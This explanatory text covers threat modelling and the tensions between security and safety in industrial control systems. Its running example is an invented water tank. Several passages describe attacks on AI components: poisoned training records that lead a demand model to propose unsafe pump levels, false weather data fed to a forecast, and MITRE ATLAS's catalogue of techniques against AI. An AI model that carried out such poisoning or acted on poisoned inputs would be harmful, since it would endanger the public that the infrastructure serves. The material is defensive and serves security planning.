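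The agencies therefore recommend first making an inventory of every Siemens controller, its firmware version and the computers that can program it. Finding a flaw like the one in Forescout's test requires more detail, because a controller's brand name does not show who made the networking component inside. A software bill of materials lists the components in each product. With one for every controller, a utility could search all 50 stations for a faulty component in minutes.

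A matching list for AI would record each model's version, supplier, training data and weight hash, along with the machines that use it. If the vendor discovered that someone had poisoned its training archive, the utility could identify the pumps that used the affected model and return them to fixed switching levels.

Inventories go out of date, and a compromised device can misreport what it contains. The agencies advise comparing firmware with a known good copy, but if the PLC supplies the firmware, altered firmware could return a clean version. Reading the memory chip directly is more reliable, though it usually means taking the PLC out of service.

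## Threat modelling across information, AI and machinery

An inventory lists a plant's parts, but the owner also needs a threat model to show how an attacker might use them. A threat model is a structured account of what to protect, from whom, which routes an attack could take and what it would do. Analysts have several established methods for building one. These methods have different starting points, so analysts tend to find different dangers depending on which one they use.

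| Method | Takes in | Produces | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199 | The types of information in a system | A low, moderate or high rating for each of the three goals | Attackers, their routes and how likely an attack is |
| STRIDE | A diagram of data flows | A list of threats to each part of the diagram | Physical consequences; attacks with several stages |
| MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS | Knowledge of how attackers behave | Catalogues of attackers' aims and techniques | Accidents; effects on a particular plant |
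| ISO/SAE 21434 | A vehicle's assets and the ways to attack them | Ratings of impact and feasibility, combined into a risk value | Attacks that alter nothing in the vehicle |
| STPA-Sec | The losses to avoid and a diagram of who controls what | Unsafe control actions and their possible causes | Likelihood; data theft that changes no action |

### Rating each goal

US federal agencies rate their systems under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004). For each type of information, an agency estimates how much a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could harm its operations, its assets or individuals. The rating is low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm such as a significant financial loss, and high for severe or catastrophic harm such as loss of life.

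A system usually holds several types of information, and its rating for each goal is the highest rating given to any of them. The standard calls this rule the "high water mark". In one of the standard's examples, a power plant's control system distributes electricity to a large military installation and holds both live sensor data and routine office records.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
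|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Office records | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system, by the rule | Low | High | High |
| Whole system, after the managers' review | Moderate | High | High |

The managers raised the confidentiality rating to moderate, higher than the rating for either type of information, because a breach could also reveal how the system itself worked.

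A reader who sees only the merged rating in the last row can't tell that false sensor data could be catastrophic while a false entry in the office records would do little harm. Staff may then spend as much effort protecting the office records as the sensor data. The rule is still sensible when both types of information share a computer, because an intruder who gets in through the office records may reach the sensor data too. To treat them differently, the plant has to separate them physically or on the network.

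Taking the highest rating also doesn't account for how harms add up. Suppose a utility has 50 stations like the water tank and rates the integrity of each pump's settings as moderate, since one flood would cause significant damage but probably kill nobody. If one password gives access to all 50 stations, an intruder could flood 50 streets at once, but the highest rating would still be moderate. The managers would have to use their judgement to raise it, as those at the power plant did for confidentiality.

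In a footnote, FIPS 199 leaves running programs out of the rating "in the interest of simplification", assuming that the information they handle already gives a suitable worst case. This is the most important omission for AI, because a model can turn accurate, properly protected readings into a disastrous command, and a rating of the readings may not reveal this.

*Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, a NIST bulletin (Radack, 2004), describes the rating as the starting point for choosing security measures. The rating is not meant to be a complete threat model, and the agency then adjusts the measures to specific threats and local conditions, checks that they work and determines the remaining risk.

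### Finding threats on a diagram

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, starts with a diagram of a system's parts and the data that pass between them. Analysts mark the trust boundaries, where data passing from one part to another should not be trusted automatically. They then look for six kinds of threat, whose initials give the method its name. *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) uses STRIDE-LM, a later version that adds lateral movement.

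| Threat | Example at the water tank |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A laptop on the network poses as the level sensor |
| Tampering | An intruder changes the upper switching level to 5.0 m |
| Repudiation | A vendor's engineer denies having changed a setting, and no log shows who did |
| Information disclosure | A competitor copies the demand model |
| Denial of service | A jammer blocks the level readings |
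| Elevation of privilege | Someone with permission to view the operator's screen gains permission to change settings |
| Lateral movement | An intruder moves from the model's computer to the PLC |

Tampering violates integrity, disclosure violates confidentiality, and denial of service violates availability. The other categories help analysts find the steps that lead to such a breach. Repudiation also matters after an incident, when investigators need to know who gave a command.

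The diagram limits which threats an analyst can find with STRIDE. Huang and colleagues point out that the method generally relies on complete documentation, while the drawings of long-lived plants are often outdated or missing. An analyst whose drawing omits the vendor's link will list no threats to that link. STRIDE's categories also don't indicate how much time there is to respond to a threat. A false reading is classed as "tampering" both at a protective relay, which has milliseconds to act, and at the tank, where there are minutes to respond.

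Analysts can add an attack tree, which breaks an attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it. To flood the street, an attacker must keep the pump running and the float switch must fail. If an attacker keeps the pump running once in ten years on average, and the switch is stuck 2% of the time, multiplying the two gives one flood in 500 years. The calculation holds only if the two events are independent. An attacker who knows when the switch is out of service can wait for that day, and the estimate then rises towards once in ten years.

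### Catalogues of attackers' behaviour

Attackers do try to defeat protective equipment, and one widely used catalogue treats this as a separate aim. ATT&CK, maintained by the US non-profit organisation MITRE, sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, the reasons for an action, and techniques, the ways of carrying it out. Its matrix for industrial control systems has 12 tactics. Most of them, such as gaining access and avoiding detection, would also apply to an office network. WaterISAC's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK for ICS as Common Lexicon for Industrial Cyber Defense Strategy*, a notice from the US water sector's information-sharing body, singles out two tactics as specific to industry:

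- "Inhibit response function" means stopping safety equipment or operators from responding to a failure or an unsafe state. Triton's attack on the refinery's safety controllers fits here.
- "Impair process control" means manipulating, disabling or damaging the control of the physical process. An intruder who changed the tank's switching levels would be doing this.

The first of these has 14 techniques in MITRE's matrix, more than any other tactic, and the second has five. The count is a rough indication of how many ways there are to disable protection, not a measure of danger. Such an attack can go unnoticed, like a stuck float switch, because protective functions are usually dormant, as CISA's *Inhibit Response Function (TA0107)* points out.

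A companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 edition had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. It also introduced grades for the evidence behind each technique, such as "feasible" for one that has worked in research. These grades would help an analyst avoid giving a laboratory sticker attack the same weight as a method that criminals already use. MITRE (2026) reports that one of its projects has contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS and expanded the catalogue's coverage of language models and AI agents.

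CISA and its partners advise security teams to add techniques from ATLAS when they use ATT&CK's enterprise matrix. That combination leaves out the two industrial tactics, so a team protecting a plant also needs the industrial matrix. Even with all three, analysts have to work out for themselves how the techniques connect. In the example of the poisoned holiday records, ATLAS covers the poisoning and the industrial matrix covers the harm to the process. How one leads to the other depends on local facts, such as whether an operator checks the model's proposals and what range the PLC accepts.

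The catalogues also need regular checking for updates. MITRE's *May 2026 ICS Updates* (2026) lists changes to the industrial matrix in version 19.1 of ATT&CK, so a threat model built on an older version may use outdated entries.

### The road-vehicle method

Carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. Assessors following it start with an asset, such as the message that commands the brakes, and consider what could happen to road users if the asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. They rate the impact on safety, finances, vehicle operation and privacy separately, from negligible to severe.

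| Invented example | Safety | Financial | Operational | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker blocks the brake command | Severe | Major | Severe | Negligible |
| A thief copies the car's location history | Negligible | Moderate | Negligible | Major |

Keeping the four ratings separate shows who needs to act. From a single score, a manager might see that both cases are serious but not that they need different people, since the brake engineer can do little about the location history.

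The assessors next work out how an attacker could reach the asset and rate how feasible each route is. One permitted approach is to consider the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attacker would need. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the carmaker decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

AI can make a feasibility rating go out of date quickly. In Forescout's test, adapting an attack to a second PLC took hours of expert supervision, but producing two further versions took 12 minutes. A rating based on the first adaptation would greatly overstate the effort needed for the later versions.

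Starting with the car's assets also causes difficulty with AI. A sticker on a stop sign may cause a crash without altering or blocking any asset in the car, so assessors who only go through those assets could overlook it. The four impact categories also don't directly measure how many vehicles are affected. If the same weakness exists in 100,000 cars, the assessors need to consider what happens if many of them fail at once.

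### Starting from unsafe actions

William Young and Nancy Leveson developed STPA-Sec from a safety method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury or a town without water. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, including people. For each command, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. At the tank, the commands are to start and stop the pump:

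- Nobody gives the command when it is needed. The pump stays off at 2.0 m, and the town's supply runs low.
- Someone gives the command when it is dangerous. The pump starts while a mechanic has a hand inside it.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The stop command arrives after the level has reached the float switch.
- The action ends too soon or goes on too long. The pump runs for only a few seconds at a time and wears out.

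Only then do the analysts look for causes, which can be attacks, faults or honest mistakes.

A data-centred list of threats can easily miss the injury to the mechanic. Suppose the level is 1.9 m, the sensor reports 1.9 m, and the PLC sends an authentic start command on time. No one has stolen, altered or blocked any data, but the pump can still injure the mechanic. The PLC has no information about the mechanic, so the mechanic appears on no data-flow diagram. An attacker could exploit this by lowering the level reading during a maintenance visit, but the injury could also happen without an attack. The remedy is a power switch beside the pump that the mechanic can padlock in the off position, which keeps the pump off whatever the PLC commands.

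Analysts are more likely to find the theft of the tank's readings with a data-centred list. The vendor's link could give an intruder months of measurements that show when a factory is closed, and a burglar might pay for that information. The pump would still start and stop correctly, so a search for unsafe pump commands would miss the theft. STPA-Sec can include this case if the analysts count privacy among the possible losses, but engineers thinking about floods and injuries may leave it out.

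STPA-Sec also doesn't produce likelihoods. It can give the owner a long list of unsafe actions and causes without showing which to address first.

### Measuring impact and effort

Control engineers have tried to put numbers on the physical side of a threat model. Anand and colleagues review two main kinds of measure. An impact measure gives the most harm an attacker can do without setting off an alarm:

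I = max J(a), subject to f_D(r) ≤ τ.

Here a is the false data, and J measures how far the process departs from what the operator wants. The function f_D turns the residual r into an alarm score, and τ is the alarm threshold.

A resource measure gives the fewest sensors or actuators an attacker has to control to stay hidden:

S_j = min (number of channels altered), subject to f_D(r) ≤ τ and channel j being one of them.

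A low S_j means that an attacker needs to falsify few other channels in order to falsify channel j. Some versions add up the sizes of the false signals instead of counting channels.

For the slow-drift attack on the tank's sensor, let J be the error in the reported level after an hour, or 60 readings. The plain alarm allows an error of almost 5 cm per reading, so the impact measure I is just under 3 m. With the cumulative-sum alarm, the error after n readings has to stay below (n + 10) cm, so I is just under 70 cm. The resource measure is 1 because the tank has only one level sensor. An independent second sensor would raise it to 2. Neither measure includes the float switch, which can prevent the flood without using any of these data.

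A measure can also reveal that an alarm monitors the wrong place. Anand and colleagues simulated seven connected tanks in which the operator needed to keep the level in tank 6 steady but measured only tank 1. False commands to the water supply pushed the level in tank 6 far from its target while the alarm score stayed under its threshold. Putting a sensor in tank 6 would be a better remedy than changing the threshold.

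For the resource measure, they use a standard 14-bus test grid with five generators as an example. For each generator, they calculated how many other actuators an attacker would need to make an attack on it perfectly undetectable. They rated the likelihood of attack as high for the easiest generator, which required 2, and low for the hardest, which required 6. Effort is a reasonable guide to likelihood when nothing else is known, but an attacker may prefer a difficult target that supplies a hospital. Counting actuators also treats them as equally hard to reach, even if one password gives access to all six.

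These results depend on the worst-case assumption that the attacker fully knows the plant and its alarm. Unless they state otherwise, Anand and colleagues also assume that the attacker alters either sensor readings or commands to the equipment, but not both. This can make the modelled attacker weaker than a real one, because it rules out covert attacks.

An attack designed for an approximate model of the plant will leave small mismatches in the data. An operator whose own model is accurate can recognise these as signs of an attack, but may otherwise attribute them to errors in the model.

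When the plant's behaviour is uncertain, analysts can calculate the impact for many possible cases and summarise the results. Suppose the utility considers 100 equally likely patterns of demand. The worst hidden attack spills nothing in 90 of them, 10 cubic metres in eight and 100 cubic metres in two. The average spill is 2.8 cubic metres, the average over the worst ten cases is 28, and the worst case is 100. An insurer with thousands of tanks might use the overall average, but people living below this tank would care more about the worst case and the average of the worst ten.

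The measures also have technical limits. Anand and colleagues note that finding the exact resource measure can be computationally impractical for a large network, so analysts may have to use an upper bound. The value can also change sharply when the network changes. A power grid that is well protected in one configuration may be easy to attack after part of it disconnects, so the operator needs to repeat the calculation.

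Choosing J requires a judgement about what matters. One study in the review compared nine types of attack on water networks by total overflow, the time tanks spent at a low level and the change in the pumps' power use. An analyst who measured only overflow would record no impact from an attack that left the town without water.

### One threat model for the water tank

The following model combines the methods, taking scenarios from the data flows and the AI catalogue, physical effects from the control loop, and times from the earlier calculations. An "independent barrier" is one that still works if the attack succeeds.

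| Scenario | Goal violated | Physical effect | Time available | Independent barrier | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor: readings slowly drift too low | Integrity | The pump overfills the tank | About 57 min until the level reaches 3.6 m | Float switch | Readings that are too high would let the tank run low |
| AI forecast: false weather data leads to switching levels of 1.5 m and 2.8 m before a power cut | Integrity of the model's input | The tank holds less water when the pump loses power | 16 min 40 s from 1.5 m to the low limit | None, because the PLC accepts both levels | The town runs short during the power cut |
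| Training data: poisoned holiday records lead to a proposal of 3.8 m | Integrity | None if the PLC refuses; otherwise the tank overfills | Until the next public holiday | The PLC's limit of 3.3 m, then the float switch | Poisoning could also produce harmful proposals within the limits |
| Controller: an intruder reprograms the PLC to keep the pump off | Integrity of the program | The tank runs low | 25 min from 2.0 m | None | The supply is unreliable until someone starts the pump by hand |
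| Vendor link: an intruder copies drawings and readings | Confidentiality | None at first | Days to years before a later attack | None once the intruder has the copies | The intruder learns that one switch prevents overflow |
| Lost network: commands stop reaching the pump at 2.0 m | Availability | A timer runs the pump, and the level slowly falls if demand is high | Over 4 hours if demand is 10% above normal | Timer at the pump, and the float switch | A long interruption or a burst main could empty the tank |

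The barrier column shows that the float switch protects against overflow whatever the cause, but no equally independent barrier protects against a low tank. A second float switch at 1.0 m, wired to start the pump without the PLC, would leave 8 minutes 20 seconds before the level reached the low limit. It would protect against the reprogrammed PLC and readings that are too high. It would not help in a power cut, for which the utility would need a generator or more water in reserve.

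The new switch would also endanger the mechanic again, because it could start the pump if the tank ran low during a repair. The padlocked switch therefore has to cut the pump's power, not just block commands from the PLC. The upper float switch should also override the lower one, in case the lower one sticks.

The table gives no likelihoods. The framework of Hatami and colleagues requires an estimate of each threat's likelihood, its impact, how hard it is to detect and what a defence would cost. These are worth estimating, but a small utility has no statistics on how often attackers poison holiday records. A figure such as 3% a year would be a guess, though it could look like a measurement in a spreadsheet. Cost is easier to estimate. A second float switch is simple and adds no delay to the control loop, so it may be worth installing even if the chance of an attack is very uncertain.

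The threat model needs revising whenever the plant changes. CISA and its partners also recommend regularly adding AI-specific attacks to it, such as adversarial inputs and data poisoning. The biggest change at the tank would be letting the AI model command the pump directly. The PLC's limits on proposed settings would then no longer apply, and the forecast and training-data rows would need new barriers, such as the override described earlier.

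### Whether the methods work

It is hard to show that a threat model has prevented an attack, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Counting the threats that different teams or methods find in the same system is easier, but a long list may still omit the one that matters. It is therefore sensible to have more than one team examine a system and to avoid treating any list as complete.

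Language models could make the first draft of a threat model much faster to produce. Huang and colleagues built a tool called ASTRAL for plants with incomplete documents. A language model (Mistral Medium 3.1 in most of their work) turns a diagram into a structured description of the system, lists threats under STRIDE-LM and builds an attack tree. Finally, ASTRAL turns the results into a Bayesian network, a map of how the probability of one event depends on others, and calculates a risk score.

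The researchers tried the tool on three systems. One was a reconstruction of a district heating system in Ukraine, where the FrostyGoop malware had cut heating to more than 600 apartment buildings for two days. The others were a medical monitoring system and a set of solar installations. The researchers ran the full tool and four altered versions ten times on each system. The table gives the average number of trust boundaries they counted as valid.

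| Version | Heating | Medical | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tool | 5.1 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Text only, no diagrams | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Without the rules that restrict the model's answers | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| More random choice of words (high temperature) | 7.5 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Choice restricted to the likeliest words (low top-p) | 6.7 | 8.6 | 5.4 |

Removing the diagrams reduced the count in all three cases, by 43% for the solar installations. This supports giving the model pictures as well as text. The last two rows are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues suggest that randomness helps the model get past its first assumptions, but a low top-p, which makes the output less random, also raised the count for the heating and medical systems. Without a correct answer to compare against, we can't tell whether the extra boundaries were correct.

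Two other scores assessed the structure of the results. Whenever the restricting rules were on, every part of the reconstructed system was reachable from a documented entry point, and no attack path skipped a barrier it would have to cross. Without the rules, the tool produced no usable attack models. The coherence of a description was evidently a poor sign of its usability, because another language model rated the versions without rules as slightly more coherent than the full tool's in all three cases. For the heating system, for example, the scores were 4.89 out of 5 without the rules and 4.85 for the full tool.

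The risk scores are less precise than they look. For the heating system, the tool estimated a 34.04% chance of a successful attack and a 62.04% chance of severe impact, and multiplied them to get a risk of 21.12%. The inputs are much rougher than these figures imply. In the solar installations, for example, a calibration step raised the estimated exposure for one weakness, physical access to the inverters' settings, from 0.11 to 0.48. A plant owner could reasonably use such scores to compare two defences under the same assumptions, but not to determine the actual chance of an attack.

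Fourteen experienced security practitioners also watched a demonstration, tried the tool and filled in a survey. On average, they rated its usefulness 4.64 out of 5 and the trustworthiness and reliability of its output 4.00, the lowest of the four ratings. One called it a strong "first-cut" tool. All 14 came from the first author's professional network, and they assessed one case study. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measured opinions, not how accurately or completely the tool reconstructed a system. They plan to compare the tool with standard threat-modelling software.

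Accuracy matters most where the documents have gaps. The tool's instructions limited the model to describing what was visible in the diagram, but the researchers also credit the tool with reconstructing login procedures and network divisions that the diagrams didn't show. Some of these may be good inferences from how such plants usually work, but an unusual plant may lack these features. If the tank's drawing still included a float switch that had been removed, the model would probably count it as a barrier, and the threat model would show the street as protected. Someone who knows the site should compare the reconstructed diagram with the equipment before anyone relies on the threats or scores derived from it.

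## Where security and physical operation conflict, and what the rules say

The second float switch proposed for the water tank would protect the town's supply but could start the pump while a mechanic was working on it. Security measures can cause similar problems, such as a password that locks an operator out of a pump's controls during a flood or a software update that stops the pump. Many engineers settle such conflicts with the slogan that office IT puts confidentiality first and operational technology (OT) puts availability first.

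### Whether availability comes first

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (NIST SP 800-82; Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the standard US reference, gives a different order. It says that information security programmes typically put confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability, while OT puts safety first, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality. The guide adds that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable".

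Its comparison of IT and OT explains why availability ranks so high. Restarting a computer is a normal remedy in an office, but it may be unacceptable in a plant whose process runs continuously. Plants often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. IT components last about three to five years and OT components 10 to 15, so a plant may depend on equipment its maker no longer supports.

The guide does not always rank confidentiality, integrity and availability in the same order. Its advice on rating systems says availability is generally the greatest concern in OT, then reproduces the FIPS 199 power plant example, in which sensor data rate high for both integrity and availability. Butrimas, quoted in Industrial Cyber's *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity*, thinks the guide leans too far towards IT. He objected that its executive summary lists confidentiality,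 integrity and availability, which are priorities for protecting data. He also complained that the guide names many officials but no leader, so the job may go to a security chief trained in computer science.

NIST has begun revising the guide. Its January *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes adding more guidance on AI, digital twins (working software models of a plant) and zero trust, and moving the guide's tailored set of OT security measures into a separate document. The 2023 edition remains current.

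The Triton attack is hard to reconcile with putting availability first. Some of the refinery's safety controllers stopped normal operation because they could no longer verify the integrity of their own code, which was the right response for a safety system.

It makes more sense to rank the goals separately for each function, according to the hazard that follows from each loss.

| Function at the tank | If an outsider reads it | If an attacker falsifies it | If it is missing for 10 minutes |
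|---|---|---|---|
| Level reading | Little immediate harm | The tank overfills or runs low | The level moves by up to 60 cm at usual demand |
| Remote stop command | Little harm | The pump stops when the town needs water | Someone has to stop the pump on site |
| Drawing of the float switch | An intruder learns that one switch prevents overflow | A mechanic may wire the switch wrongly | Little harm, unless a repair is under way |
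| Demand forecast | It may reveal a factory's shifts | The PLC refuses extreme settings but accepts poor ones | The PLC uses its fixed levels |

Integrity matters most for the reading, availability for the stop command, and confidentiality arguably for the drawing. The ranking also depends on how long a loss lasts. Losing the reading for ten minutes is a nuisance, but with the pump off, the tank level can fall from 2.0 m to below its low limit in half an hour.

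A fixed order is easy for tired staff to remember. Ranking by hazard takes more work, which staff must do before an incident. "Safety first" is still a good default for cases nobody has analysed, provided someone has determined which state is safe.

### Patching a running controller

In the August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA tell owners to install critical patches as soon as possible, starting with internet-facing controllers, and to test every update before installing it on working equipment. This testing can delay the urgent patches.

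Security staff want to patch quickly because attackers are already using known flaws, while engineers want to wait because a faulty patch can stop the process just as an attacker can. Stouffer and colleagues say that both the supplier and the user need to test OT updates thoroughly, and that a system may need revalidation afterwards. This is hardest for safety controllers, because an assessor approved a particular version of the software and a patch may require a new assessment before the plant can rely on the controller again.

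*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide by CISA and four other US departments and agencies, recommends patching during planned maintenance unless the risk of an attack is unusually large. Until a patch is installed, the owner should isolate the vulnerable equipment, watch it more closely or block attack traffic in the network. Remote access systems and devices at the network's edge need patches more often because they protect everything behind them.

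Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance each day of exploiting a flaw in the tank's PLC through the vendor's link, and the next maintenance window is 60 days away. Closing the link cuts the daily chance to 0.01%. An untested patch has a 2% chance of making the PLC malfunction, and a tested one 0.2%.

| Choice | Chance of a successful attack before patching | Chance that the patch causes a malfunction |
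|---|---|---|
| Patch today without testing | About 0% | 2% |
| Leave the link open, test, and patch after 60 days | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Close the link today, test, and patch after 60 days | 0.6% | 0.2% |

With these invented figures, closing the link and waiting is clearly best. If the utility could not close the link, patching today would be better than waiting, especially because a bad patch would fail at a time the staff had chosen, with someone standing beside the pump.

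Running the safety function on its own controller, or on a plain float switch, can reduce the conflict further because engineers can then patch the ordinary PLC without reopening the safety assessment.

### Passwords in an emergency

Staff at the smaller Polish heating plant got past the attacker's password by resetting their controllers to factory settings. The reset was a form of emergency access, and an intruder with physical access to the controllers could also have used it.

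Without log-in controls, anyone who reaches the plant's network can change its settings. But a control designed for an office can be dangerous at a pump. Suppose the operator's screen locks for ten minutes after five wrong passwords. In that time, the level can rise from 3.0 m to the float switch. An intruder could also enter wrong passwords on purpose to keep the operator out.

CISA's zero trust guide calls emergency access "non-negotiable". It recommends written procedures and "break-glass" accounts, which work for a limited time and leave a record for auditors. It also warns that if temporary access is slow to arrive, staff will set up unofficial routes. Stouffer and colleagues similarly want strict access control that doesn't interfere with how people operate the machine.

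A workable arrangement at the tank would separate running the pump from changing its settings. A hand switch beside the pump would need no password, because the pump house is locked. Anyone at the operator's screen could always stop the pump, but changing the switching levels would require a personal log-in, and changing them from outside the site would also require a second proof of identity. A break-glass account would work for four hours and alert a supervisor as soon as someone used it.

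A burglar in the pump house could still run the pump by hand. That risk is easier to accept than a screen that locks operators out during a flood, because a burglar who got that far could also physically damage the pump.

### Encryption, timing and inspection

The protective relay described earlier had 40 milliseconds for sensing, computing and communication. If its message passed through two encrypting gateways that each added 2 milliseconds, the relay would probably still work. If each gateway added 15 milliseconds under heavy traffic, encryption alone would take 30 of the 40 milliseconds, and a test under light traffic would not reveal the problem.

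Encryption can also keep defenders from detecting malicious messages. Many PLCs cannot run anti-malware software, so Stouffer and colleagues suggest using a firewall that inspects the contents of messages and blocks malicious ones. Such a firewall cannot inspect messages encrypted between the PLC and an engineer's workstation.

Without encryption, an eavesdropper on the network can learn how the plant works. According to CISA's guide, most OT networks have neither encryption nor authentication. The guide prioritizes authentication through digital signatures, which leave the contents of a message readable. Where encryption is justified, it recommends encrypting the parts of a message that reveal its purpose, such as which register a command changes. It treats frequent process readings as less sensitive but still recommends encrypting archives of them.

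The guide also says signatures are safer for operations because an expired certificate will not stop the plant if messages remain readable. That depends on how the receiver treats the expired certificate. If a pump rejects every message it cannot verify, it will stop acting on the PLC's commands even though they are readable, and if it accepts all such messages, the signatures add little protection. The receiver could instead accept a correct signature from a recently expired certificate and alert staff, while rejecting any message whose signature is wrong.

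For most plants, it makes sense to sign messages inside the control network and encrypt those that cross its boundary. The guide calls for encryption on links to vendors and between sites. A gateway at the boundary can decrypt incoming traffic, inspect it and pass it on, so the relay never has to wait for decryption. Old equipment that supports neither signing nor encryption can also sit behind a gateway. The gateway then becomes a valuable target for attackers and needs prompt patching.

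### Isolating a compromised machine

Disconnecting an infected office laptop interrupts its owner's work for an afternoon, but disconnecting an infected controller can stop a physical process or leave it running unsupervised. If the plant leaves a compromised machine connected, however, the intruder may reach other machines.

According to CISA's guide, if an attacker has reached the safety network, the owner can shut the plant down, accepting a financial loss to avoid a possible injury. But the plant can keep running if the compromised machine is an engineering workstation that is already disconnected. The guide recommends that owners decide such cases beforehand, name the people who may order a disconnection, and work out with operators how long each part of the plant can run alone. It also recommends designing each network zone to keep working without the others.

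At the tank, malware on the demand model's computer is easy to handle, because the PLC can return to 2.0 m and 3.0 m as soon as someone unplugs the computer. Malware on the PLC is harder to handle, because disconnecting the PLC from the network may leave the malicious program running, while switching the PLC off stops automatic filling. If the level is at 2.0 m when the PLC is switched off, someone has to reach the pump within 25 minutes.

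Guidance on response and recovery in industrial control systems is still developing. NIST (2026) released a first draft of a guide in May and took comments until July.

### An agent that decides when to reboot

Software could decide how to respond to an attack more quickly than people can. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes an agent trained to decide when to reset parts of a small industrial network during an attack. The network had three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks, all emulated in software. The attacker started with access to the office network and tried to tamper with the tanks.

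The agent could not see the attacker. Every 30 seconds it received six packet counts: one for traffic between the parts of the network, one for traffic between each of the three supervisory computers and the office, and one for traffic between each of the two PLCs and the supervisory computers. It then chose one of seven actions: do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset rebooted the target and changed its password and network address, which removed the attacker but could interrupt operations.

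Le and Stadler assigned a penalty to each stage of the attack and each reset, and trained the agent to minimize the expected total.

| Condition or action | Cost in each 30-second step |
|---|---|
| Attacker has scanned a supervisory computer | 0.2 |
| Attacker has gained access to it | 1.5 |
| Attacker has learned from it how to control the PLCs | 3.5 |
| Attacker has corrupted a tank process | 10 |
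| Agent resets one computer | 2 |
| Agent resets one tank process | 3 |
| Agent resets everything | 12 |

To measure how attacks affect packet counts, the researchers attacked the emulated network and recorded 40,000 periods, about 14 days of traffic. Measuring how the counts depended on every combination of network condition and defensive action would have taken roughly 100 million observations, so they assumed that the counts depended only on what the attacker was doing at the time.

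The agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its choices according to the penalties that follow. Each training run covered 50,000 simulated attacks of 100 steps each. The simulator ran these in about an hour on a laptop processor, while in real time they would have taken almost five years.

The best version kept 500 estimates of how far the attacker had got and updated them with each set of counts. In simulation, it performed better than a fixed rule and two versions that used the recent counts directly. It also outperformed those two versions in the emulated network, where Le and Stadler tested it 20 times against each of three attackers. One attacker went straight for the tanks, one explored the network first, and one avoided components that the agent had recently reset. The agent performed nearly as well as an ideal defender that could see everything,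 though it did less well in the emulated network than in the simulator.

The ideal comparison slightly favours the agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent updates its guesses with a model that includes the attacker's behaviour. A real defender would rarely have such a description of the attacker. Le and Stadler did not test the agent on other networks or against other types of attack. They also assumed that every action takes effect at once, whereas a real controller needs time to restart.

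The study's most serious limit is that it does not yet consider operational safety, which Le and Stadler leave for future work on an industrial testbed. The agent counts a cost of 3 for resetting a tank process, whatever the water level. Suppose a reset stops the pump at the invented tank for five minutes and the level falls by 30 cm. This hardly matters if the level starts at 2.0 m, but if it starts at 0.7 m, the tank drops below its low limit.

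The fixed rule used for comparison resets a process when the expected cost of corruption exceeds the cost of the reset. Since corruption costs 10 and a reset costs 3, the rule can interrupt a process when the estimated probability of tampering is only 31%. That threshold may be right for a pump that restarts in seconds, but not for a furnace that takes a day to reheat.

A separate safety check could make such agents more acceptable. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic defence that keeps changing the network so that an intruder's map of it goes out of date. A learned digital twin blocks any change that would make the plant unsafe. On SWaT, a water treatment testbed, the defence cut the success of attackers' scans by 85%. It caused no safety violations in 50 runs, compared with five for the closest rival that used reinforcement learning. The 99th-percentile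 variation in message timing was 8.9 milliseconds, within the 50 allowed for control.

Fifty runs without a violation are encouraging, but the true violation rate could still be almost 6%. The twin is also a learned model, so it may be wrong about conditions missing from its training data. At the tank, a fixed rule forbidding any automatic reset below 1.0 m could do part of the twin's job. For now, such agents seem better suited to recommending resets to an operator, or to resetting supervisory computers that the process can run without for a few minutes.

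### Logs that also record people

Investigators need logs to find out whether a robot hit a shelf because of an attack, a software error or a worker's command. OT equipment often keeps few logs, and CISA's guide recommends recording every session with special access. But these recordings also show how fast an engineer works and when she takes a break. A mobile robot's camera records colleagues who never touched the robot and visitors who may not know it has a camera.

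A security team might want to keep all the video from a robot that carries parts around a factory for eight hours a day. The team wants to store it for a year because an intruder may go unnoticed for months, but the workers object that their employer could use it to monitor them. EU data protection law supports the workers' objection to some extent, since it requires an employer to have a specific purpose for personal data and to keep no more than is necessary for that purpose.

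The two sides need different data for most purposes. Commands, software versions, speeds and distances to obstacles reveal a lot about an attack and fairly little about people, so the factory could keep them for a year. The robot could delete video after a minute unless something unusual happens, such as an emergency stop. With ten such events a day and one minute saved for each, it would keep ten minutes of video instead of 480. It could blur faces before saving, and opening a file could require both a security officer and a workers' representative.

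This would lose some evidence. If an attacker placed a misleading sign that never triggered a stop, the video of it would be gone within a minute. The factory could add triggers for unexplained detours, but it still could not reconstruct everything. The logs also need protection from theft, since they include a year of the robot's movements.

### Where the two sides agree

Many of the best measures serve security and safety equally well. Least privilege gives each person and program only the access their job requires. This stops an intruder with a stolen vendor password from changing a pump's settings, and it also stops an engineer who has connected to the wrong station from changing them by mistake.

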